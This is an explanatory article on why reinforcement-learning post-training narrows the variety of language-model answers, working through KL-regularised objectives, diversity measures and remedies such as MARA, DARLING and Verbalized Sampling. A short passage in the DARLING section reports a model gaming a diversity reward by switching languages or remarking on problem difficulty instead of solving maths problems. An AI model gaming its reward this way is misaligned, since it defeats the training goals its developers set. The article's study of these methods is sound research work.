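# How training AI systems against a single evaluator narrows their behaviour

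## How an AI system is trained against an evaluator

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text and then train it further to behave as an assistant. In much of this later training, the model produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The evaluator may be a group of people, a model of human preferences, another AI system or an automatic check. Systems trained this way tend to give fewer kinds of answer than the models they started from, and different developers' systems tend to give similar answers. Researchers disagree about the cause and about how much of the lost variety was worth having.

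"Write a metaphor about time" is a request with many good answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave it to 25 language models, fifty times each. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and used a language model to label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a sculptor in 18.4%, followed by a pickpocket and a weaver (some answers offered several metaphors). A model that Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained for *Is Convergence Inevitable?* gave a typical answer: "Time is a river that flows through us, carrying pieces of our past". This is a decent metaphor, and users will notice the sameness only if they ask many times or compare answers with other users.

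### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

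Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. The objective is still next-word prediction, but only the words in the answer count towards it. Nothing scores the model's own output during SFT, but an evaluator can still influence training by choosing the examples. For instance, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built an SFT set of about 800,000 samples for its R1 model, largely by generating answers with a partly trained version and filtering them.

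In preference training, which comes next, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make higher-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. For problems with a checkable result, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program tests whether the final answer is right.

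| Stage | What the model learns from | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Large amounts of text | None |
| SFT | Example requests and answers | None directly; people or filters select the examples |
| RLHF | Its own answers, each with a score | A reward model fitted to comparisons by people or an AI judge |
| DPO | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | The people or AI judge who compared them |
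| RLVR | Its own attempts at checkable problems | An automatic check |

An AI judge is a language model instructed to score or compare answers, often against a written list of criteria. It can replace people wherever a training method needs comparisons.

The proportions of data used at each training stage have changed considerably. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 requests for the reward model, and 31,000 requests for reinforcement learning. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, most of them written by other language models, and about a million preference pairs, followed by an RLVR stage of about 10,000 problems. Some developers now train separate specialists by reinforcement learning and then train one final model to match them all. Kimi K3 had nine specialists and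 NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. In these systems, evaluators influence the final model partly through the specialists.

Leading AI companies do not publish full details of their training, so research on the stage at which models lose variety relies heavily on open models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. The "Instruct" version went through SFT, then DPO on about 260,000 pairs of responses, some judged by a GPT model, and finally RLVR.

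### From comparisons to a reward

Reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for comparing items in pairs. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the request and r(x, y) is the reward, a number that measures how good y is as an answer to x. The exponential function, exp, turns any number into a positive one. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With no gap, the judge is equally likely to choose either answer. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. To train the reward model, developers adjust r until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

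The same fitted gap can come from quite different patterns of preference among raters. If y₁ wins seven comparisons in ten, the formula gives a gap of about 0.85, whether every rater picks y₁ 70% of the time or seven raters in ten always pick y₁ and the other three always pick y₂. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, a single reward fitted to several groups of people reproduces the average of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data.

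### The objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning could simply chase the highest reward, but the standard objective also charges the model for moving away from where it started:

maximise: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π stands for the model in training, or more exactly for the probabilities it gives to every possible answer. E[r(x, y)] is its expected reward, the average score over many requests and the answers it writes. The reference model, π_ref, is the model at the start of this stage, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over answers written by the model in training, of the logarithm of how many times more probable π makes each answer than π_ref does, and it is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a large β keeps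 the model close to the reference and a small β lets it move further to increase its reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the model producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it is meant to preserve variety and stop the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

The objective has an exact solution:

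π*(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

An answer's final probability is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For any one request, the objective can be written in terms of π* as β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective.

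Suppose, for example, that the reference model produces only two metaphors for time, a river with probability 60% and a thief with probability 40%. If both earn the same reward, the exponential factors in the formula cancel and the split stays at 60 to 40, whatever β is. If the river earns one point more, its share rises to 80% with β = 1 and to 99.997% with β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, since it runs over every possible text. Reinforcement learning works towards the solution by trial and adjustment, and an actual training run may stop well short of it. DPO gets around the difficulty with algebra. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

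r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same request, so the Z term cancels out. The resulting formula for people's choices contains only the trained model, the reference model and β. Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to the comparisons, and in theory they reach the same optimum as RLHF.

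Some recipes omit the penalty. The RLVR stage of Olmo 3 has none, as Karouzos and colleagues note. The reference model is therefore only the starting point for that stage, and the closed-form solution no longer applies. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, any model that is always correct gets the maximum score, whether it can solve a problem in one way or twenty.

### Three meanings of homogenisation

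Narrowing is a loss of variety in one model's outputs for the same request. Papers often call it mode collapse or diversity collapse. Convergence means that different models give similar answers to the same request. Jiang and colleagues call narrowing "intra-model repetition" and convergence "inter-model homogeneity". Homogenisation is the general word for both.

Models can be narrow without converging, and can converge without being narrow. Ten models that each rely on a single, different metaphor are narrow but have not converged. If all ten instead draw on the same list of fifty metaphors, they have converged without being narrow, and a user finds no new metaphors by switching between them.

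Critics also apply the word to a model that behaves the same way with people who want different things. If some users want brief replies and others want thorough ones, giving everyone medium-length replies suits neither group. More random variation would not help, because a model that alternated between brief and thorough replies would still disappoint each user half the time. Counting distinct answers cannot detect this problem, because it depends on whether each answer suits the person who receives it.

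### How researchers measure variety

The most common measure of how similar a system's answers are uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers collect many answers to one request and average the cosine similarity over all pairs.

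Ecologists use another measure, the effective number of species. Applied to a sample of answers sorted into kinds, it is exp(−Σ p log p), where p is each kind's share of the sample. Four equally common kinds give 4, and a sample with one dominant kind gives a number not far above 1. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a version that doesn't require sorting. It takes the table of pairwise similarities between answers, divides it by the number of answers, and applies the same formula to the eigenvalues, which measure how much of the sample lies along each independent direction. The result is the number of completely dissimilar answers that would be equally diverse.

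Three invented samples of ten answers show how the measures differ:

| Sample | Mean similarity | Vendi score | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine identical rivers and one thief, wholly unlike them | 0.80 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Ten rewordings of the river, every pair 0.8 similar | 0.80 | 2.38 | 1 |
| Five identical rivers, five identical thieves | 0.44 | 2 | 2 |

Mean similarity does not distinguish the first sample from the second, a weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues point out. The Vendi score does, but it is higher for the rewordings because many slight differences add up. It also doesn't measure quality, so ten lines of unrelated nonsense would score very well. Friedman and Dieng advise pairing it with a measure of quality.

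Counting ideas avoids these problems, but the result depends on who sorts the answers and what counts as a single idea. In the time-metaphor data, the effective number of metaphors is 6.23 if every metaphor in every answer is counted. However, 132 of the answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number is 1.86.

Real embeddings separate different ideas less cleanly than the invented ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, against about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. A score of 0.8 is therefore much less striking than it looks. Measures of wording, by contrast, can overstate variety. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that a score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the "Think"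 version, which reasons before answering, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. It split diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items fall among them) and disparity (how far apart the kinds are), and used sets of 10,000 items in which only one of these changed at a time. Mean pairwise distance did reasonably well on simulated data, but its agreement with the true ordering fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. On those sentences, the Vendi score had an average correlation of 0.77, and graph entropy, the best measure, had 0.88. No measure was reliable on all three components, and changing the embedding model could alter a measure's results, so small differences in any of these scores deserve little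 trust.

They also need a human comparison. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might well overuse it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions, and did not use them as a baseline.

For mathematics and programming, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first but never the second, both score 50% on a single attempt. With 16 attempts, the first model scores almost 100% and the second still scores 50%. Pass@k therefore reflects variety that helps a model find a solution, but it does not measure whether the correct attempts differ from one another, so a model that gives the same correct solution to a problem every time gets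 a perfect score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues measured pass@16 of 94% to 97% for every version of Olmo 3 they tested, although the base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the finished Think model on 93%.

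## The view that reward maximisation itself removes variety

Reinforcement learning could narrow a model even if the evaluator, the data and the algorithm had no flaws. The training objective defines a target, the distribution of answers that a perfectly trained model would produce. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, count a target as varied if every high-reward answer has a high probability. They argue that the target fails this test under common settings, so better optimisation would bring a model closer to a narrow result.

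### The ratio of two answers

In the closed-form solution, an answer's probability is π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z. Dividing this expression for one answer by the same expression for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

The final ratio is therefore the ratio in the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability, and the evaluator scores them 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, the gap in scores divided by β is 1, and the higher-scoring answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.01, the gap divided by β is 10, and the higher-scoring answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, it becomes about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely. Only the size of the rewards relative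 to β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

Now suppose that both answers score 1, but the reference model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. As with the equally rewarded river and thief earlier, β doesn't affect their ratio, which stays at 9 to 1. This is the usual situation in RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, but keeps the correct ones in their original proportions.

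If the rarer answer scores 1.0 and the more common one 0.9, the two effects pull in opposite directions and balance at β = 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. With a larger β, the more common answer stays more likely. At β = 0.01, the rarer answer is about 2,400 times as likely as the more common one. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two high-reward answers. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the favoured answer changed between the runs at 0.15 and 0.10.

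The case with unequal rewards supports the argument better, because the objective itself turns a slight preference into near-certainty. With equal rewards, the objective only preserves an imbalance from before reinforcement learning began. If the reference model had split evenly between the two answers, the trained model would too.

### Reverse and forward KL

Another explanation is that the loss of variety comes from the direction of the KL penalty. The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages over answers from the model in training, while forward KL averages over answers from the reference model. Textbooks often describe reverse KL as "mode seeking", because a model that minimises it tends to settle on one peak of a distribution, and forward KL as "mass covering", because a model that minimises it tends to spread over all the peaks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this explanation for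 RLVR and proposes an approximation to forward KL as a remedy.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook description applies to models too simple to match their target. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks will cover one peak under reverse KL and stretch across both under forward KL. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly will do so under either form of KL.

Changing the penalty also changes the target. With a forward KL penalty, the optimal probability of an answer is β · π_ref / (Λ − r), where Λ is larger than the highest reward and chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The table applies both formulas to the examples above, assuming only two possible answers.

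| β | Rewards 1.0 and 0.9, equal start, reverse KL | Rewards 1.0 and 0.9, equal start, forward KL | Equal rewards, 90% and 10% start, either KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

Forward KL concentrates the model much more slowly here, so the direction of the KL divergence matters more than GX-Chen and colleagues imply. It still produces a lopsided distribution at small β, and it does not make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one that earns the same reward.

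Adding a forward KL penalty also differs from minimising the forward KL divergence to a chosen target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that minimising this divergence amounts to supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from the target, but there is no way to sample those answers directly. Methods that generate many answers and train on the high-scoring ones can be seen as approximating this fine-tuning.

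### Why training can end up narrower than its target

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. According to the ratio formula, training should have left the balance between the two numbers unchanged. But all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured, so the shape of the target cannot explain the collapse on its own.

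Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the learning process instead. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and adjusts a separate score for each, with no KL penalty. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, the ratio between two outcomes changes over time as follows:

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

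Here a is the advantage, the outcome's reward minus the average reward the model currently receives. Because the model learns from its own attempts, a common outcome gets more updates than a rare one. If both have the same positive advantage, the common one becomes even more likely relative to the rare one, which makes its next updates larger still.

For example, a model might give one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 30% of the time and a single wrong answer 10% of the time. Both correct answers score 1. Under the equation, their shares are 79% and 20% when the model reaches 99% accuracy, and 91% and 9% when it reaches 99.9%. The drift slows as errors disappear, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages approach zero.

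In one of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a program moved across a grid and could finish at either of two places with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths led to one and seven to the other. Under ordinary training, the program reached both places early on, but eventually nearly every attempt ended at the place with more paths, despite an entropy bonus, an extra reward for randomness.

With a KL penalty, the objective has a single optimum, at which the two correct answers in the example keep their original ratio of 2 to 1. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the collapse inevitable and saying that KL and entropy regularisation can only oppose it. The equation best describes training without the penalty, as in the RLVR stage of Olmo 3. It may also describe much of a run with a very weak penalty.

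*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. As the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the ideal solution approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Plain reward maximisation doesn't favour this solution over any other that gives only correct answers. Even with the penalty, a model may be unable to represent the ideal solution exactly.

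A real network can only approximate the ideal distribution, and at small β the objective ranks approximations mainly by accuracy. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct, where the ideal split among the correct ones is 20%, 44% and 36%. One approximation is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps this split. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. When β is below about 0.06, the second approximation has the higher objective value. Dymetman supports the argument with small constructed examples, so it is still unclear how much it explains in large language models.

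### The objection that no answer ever reaches zero

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same closed-form solution. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they trained one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another to catch them. They gave both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and an appendix offers a proof that these prevent mode collapse. The exponential function is always positive, so any answer with non-zero probability in the reference model also has non-zero probability at the optimum. They conclude that the model writing the errors "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

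The guarantee is correct, but it covers only whether an answer is possible, and variety depends on how often the answer appears. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the lower-scoring answer appears about once in 22,000 attempts at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, a model writing a billion answers every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have produced it. Standard language models give every possible text some probability anyway, so the guarantee would also hold for a model that almost always compares time to a river. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates near the best-scoring actions as the penalty approaches zero.

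A strong penalty preserves variety. With β = 1, a reward gap of 0.1 changes the ratio between two answers' probabilities by only about 11%. But a correct answer with a reward of 1 gains a factor of only 2.7 over a wrong answer with a reward of 0, so the model learns much less from the evaluator. This trade-off has led researchers to change the reward rather than rely on the penalty.

### Rescaling rewards to even out good answers

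GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It uses the ratio formula to work out how much extra reward a rare answer needs to become as likely as a common one. For each batch of answers, the developer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as the anchor, z, the good answer that the reference model finds most probable. Every good answer y then receives a new reward:

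r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their old reward. If two correct answers start with probabilities of 90% and 10% and β is 0.1, the common one keeps its reward of 1 and the rare one gets 1.22. At the optimum, the extra 0.22 exactly cancels the common answer's 9-to-1 starting advantage.

In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both at nearly equal rates and were right as often as ordinary runs. The results on creative questions were weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests and counted the distinct answars among ten attempts at each test question. The starting model averaged 4.01, ordinary training gave 3.96 or 3.88 depending on the algorithm, and MARA gave 4.14 with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward KL result differs noticeably from the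 others, and ordinary training had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers. Measured by embedding distance, MARA recovered none of the variety that ordinary training had removed.

MARA reduced measured quality only slightly. On the reward model used for training, it scored 15.42 and 15.33, against 15.56 for the algorithm it modified, and on a separate reward model it scored higher than both ordinary methods. In a drug-design test, it found 6,834 distinct molecules above a quality threshold, against 6,569 for the standard method, but only 59 structurally different ones, against 67.

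MARA's main drawback is that, by design, its target treats all answers above the threshold as equally good. If the threshold is 0.9, an answer scoring 0.91 should become as common as one scoring 1.0. The target also evens out probability across individual texts rather than ideas, so an idea with a thousand acceptable wordings still gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one. An answer that the evaluator wrongly scores highly gets the same bonus for being unusual as a good answer does.

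### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

Sinha and colleagues cancel the advantage of common outcomes with inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, estimated from a group of attempts at the same problem. If one correct answer appears 12 times in a group of 16 and another appears 4 times, their rewards of 1 become 1.33 and 4, so each answer contributes 16 in total. In the simplified model, they prove that training settles at probabilities proportional to the original rewards, so scores of 1.0 and 0.9 lead to a split of about 53% to 47%.

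They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions, all known in advance. They compared it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard algorithm that scores each answer against the average for its group. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, inverse probability scaling raised the share of valid solutions found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 9.5% to 61% for logical expressions. These gains in variety are much larger than MARA's, but the tasks suit inverse probability scaling well. The share of solutions found does not show how often a single attempt is valid, so these results are weak evidence about any loss of accuracy.

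When rewards are graded, making each answer's probability proportional to its reward could produce mostly mediocre answers. If one excellent answer scores 1.0 and a hundred mediocre ones score 0.1 each, the mediocre answers would together get 91% of the probability. Rewards of 1 and 0 avoid this problem because wrong answers get no probability.

The method also works only when outcomes repeat. If 16 attempts at a poem all differ, each has an estimated probability of one sixteenth and the scaling has no effect, unless the poems are first grouped by idea. Even on the causal puzzles, the results varied erratically with the settings. With the same limit on extreme rewards, the share of solutions found was 18% for groups of 4, 44% for groups of 16, 26% for groups of 32 and 42% for groups of 64. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) extends the idea of sampling in proportion to reward to continuous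 outcomes, where exact repeats do not occur.

### Rewarding variety alongside quality

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce DARLING, which adds a second evaluator to check whether texts express the same idea, a check that MARA and inverse probability scaling lack. DARLING generates a group of answers to each request and uses a trained classifier to identify which of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun, those two jokes each score 2/3 and the other two each score 1. DARLING multiplies the diversity score by the quality reward, so a poor answer gains little from being different.

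Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user requests. Another language model judged quality by comparing its answers with those of a baseline:

| Model | General win rate | Creative writing win rate | Hard prompts win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 52.6% | 68.1% | not reported | 2.28 |
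| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 31.1% | 5.49 |

Ordinary GRPO removed more than half of the distinct answers, while DARLING kept them all. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the number of distinct answers was 2.95 before training, 2.31 after GRPO and 4.26 after DARLING. When asked for one place to shop for a leather wallet, that model gave Amazon all four times before training. After DARLING, it gave Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each.

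Most of DARLING's improvement in the quality of creative writing comes from dropping a step in GRPO that rescales the rewards in each group by their spread, rather than from the diversity reward. The gain in variety depends on both changes. Dropping the step barely raises the number of distinct answers under plain GRPO, and adding the diversity reward while keeping the step raises it only to 3.35, but doing both raises it to 5.49. However, DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human judgements as the classifier used to count distinct answers, so a model trained to satisfy the first should do well on the second.

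On hard prompts, DARLING's win rate was 2.8 points below GRPO's, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. On competition mathematics, DARLING's single-attempt accuracy was 3.5 points higher than GRPO's for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points higher for a 14-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues attribute these gains to wider exploration during training.

A model can also exploit a diversity reward. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences, the model earned the reward on mathematics problems by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite training examples, limits this exploitation by counting variety only among rewrites that pass a check of the task. It then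 credits each rewrite for the variety it adds to the set.

Developers can also specify the mixture of answers they want and train towards it, as *MaD-RL* (2026) does. This avoids weighing variety against quality in a single score. But someone has to choose the mixture, and the model still has to produce a rare category often enough to learn from it. In some MaD-RL runs, a requested category fell below 2% of the outputs.

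## The view that the evaluator's tastes are the cause

If two answers earn the same reward, the standard training objective does not change their relative probabilities. But people comparing two equally good answers may prefer the one that sounds more familiar, and a reward model fitted to their choices will then score it higher. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and argue that it is a basic cause of narrowing. If they are right, even a perfect reward model would not prevent the narrowing, because it would reproduce the raters' preference.

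The hypothesis draws on older findings in psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure to them, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

### How a taste for familiar text sharpens the distribution

Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives to a text, since base models learn from a huge amount of ordinary writing. They then split the reward into three parts:

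r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y given x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, α is the strength of raters' taste for familiar text, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the request. If α is positive, an unusual answer gets a lower reward than an equally good common one.

The closed-form solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). With the new reward, that factor includes exp(α · log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term is equal for all answers to a request, so it cancels. Combining the two powers of π_ref gives

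π*(y given x) ∝ π_ref(y given x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

and ∝ means "is proportional to". Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare answers rarer.

Suppose three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, γ is 5. Raising each probability to the fifth power and rescaling gives about 92%, 7% and 1%. The rarest answer's true quality would have to be 0.46 points higher for it to become as likely as the most common one. Without the bias, 0.09 points would be enough.

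The derivation treats the base model and the reference model as the same model. Reinforcement learning normally starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, so the exact result is the SFT model's probability multiplied by the base model's probability raised to the power α/β, which still favours familiar answers.

In terms of the formula, MARA, the method that gives good but rare answers a bonus, in effect sets α to −β among good answers. This makes γ zero, so the reference probabilities no longer matter among those answers.

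Typicality bias cannot explain narrowing that occurs when an automatic check gives every correct answer the same score, however unusual the answer is. One example is the collapse in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2.

### Evidence from preference data

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher likelihood tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07. When the difference in likelihood went from one standard deviation below zero to one above, an answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to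 19 percentage points.

Five smaller base models also assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs across four other datasets. These comparisons are weaker evidence because most of the datasets have no separate correctness ratings. In one dataset, GPT-4 rather than people supplied the preferences.

The positive α shows that likelihood predicts people's choices, but not that familiarity causes them. Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Base models give low probabilities to muddled sentences, bad grammar and abrupt changes of subject, and raters have good reasons to mark these down. The estimate also doesn't adjust for length. Longer answers may be more predictable per word, because the model has more context for the later words, and raters may like long answers for other reasons.

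Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when trying to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They used Zephyr, a small open model, and obtained the less predictable stories by adding randomness or picking them from an ordinary batch. Reading eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable one in six. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. In one of the failures, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. Eight pairs read by two authors are a small sample, but a rater who prefers the more predictable of two such stories may be judging their quality correctly.

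The estimate of α also doesn't match the formula, which uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). For an answer of 200 tokens, the α in the formula would be 0.57/200, or about 0.003. With β = 0.1, γ would be only 1.03, and the split of 50%, 30% and 20% would hardly change. With β = 0.001, γ would be 3.85, and the split would become about 85.5%, 12% and 2.5%. The measured bias can therefore cause severe narrowing of long answers only if the KL penalty is very weak, though the penalty need not be as weak for short answers.

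AI judges supply many of the comparisons in modern preference data, so their tastes matter too. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training stages and had each version judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Training made the models' own stories more predictable but hardly changed how they judged. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained version's estimated preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point higher than its base model's. The data don't rule out an increase of about five points on pairs with the widest gaps in predictability.

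These judges did acquire other quirks. When asked which story was "more creative", Zephyr's SFT version chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. Developers who use a small model to reward creativity could therefore end up training for something quite different.

To test the theory directly, researchers would train one model on ordinary preferences and another on preferences corrected for familiarity, then compare how varied the models' outputs are. Zhang and colleagues instead tested a remedy that needs no training.

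### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes the prompt. A user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. A variant asks only for answers with probabilities below 10%. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. The most typical response to "name a US state" may be California, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution over states contains many states. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for this distribution, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large collection of training text.

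In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompting, measured by average embedding distance. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
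| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced more than nine-tenths of the improvement for jokes, while asking for probabilities produced nearly all of it for stories. In both cases, a model writing several answers in one response has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them, which it cannot do across separate conversations.

Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, but versions that added step-by-step reasoning or several rounds of requests improved quality in larger models. Generating several candidates takes longer and costs more than generating one.

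### Whether training destroys variety or suppresses it

If a new prompt can bring variety back, training cannot have erased all of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with poems from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, less than a quarter of the base model's. With Verbalized Sampling, the model after DPO kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

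At least part of the lost variety was therefore suppressed rather than destroyed. The size of that part is uncertain because the score does not measure whether the recovered poems resemble those the base model would have written, and some of the base model's variety may have been incoherence. The same figures also limit how much typicality bias can explain, since about 70% of the drop under ordinary prompting happened during SFT, before training used any preference comparisons.

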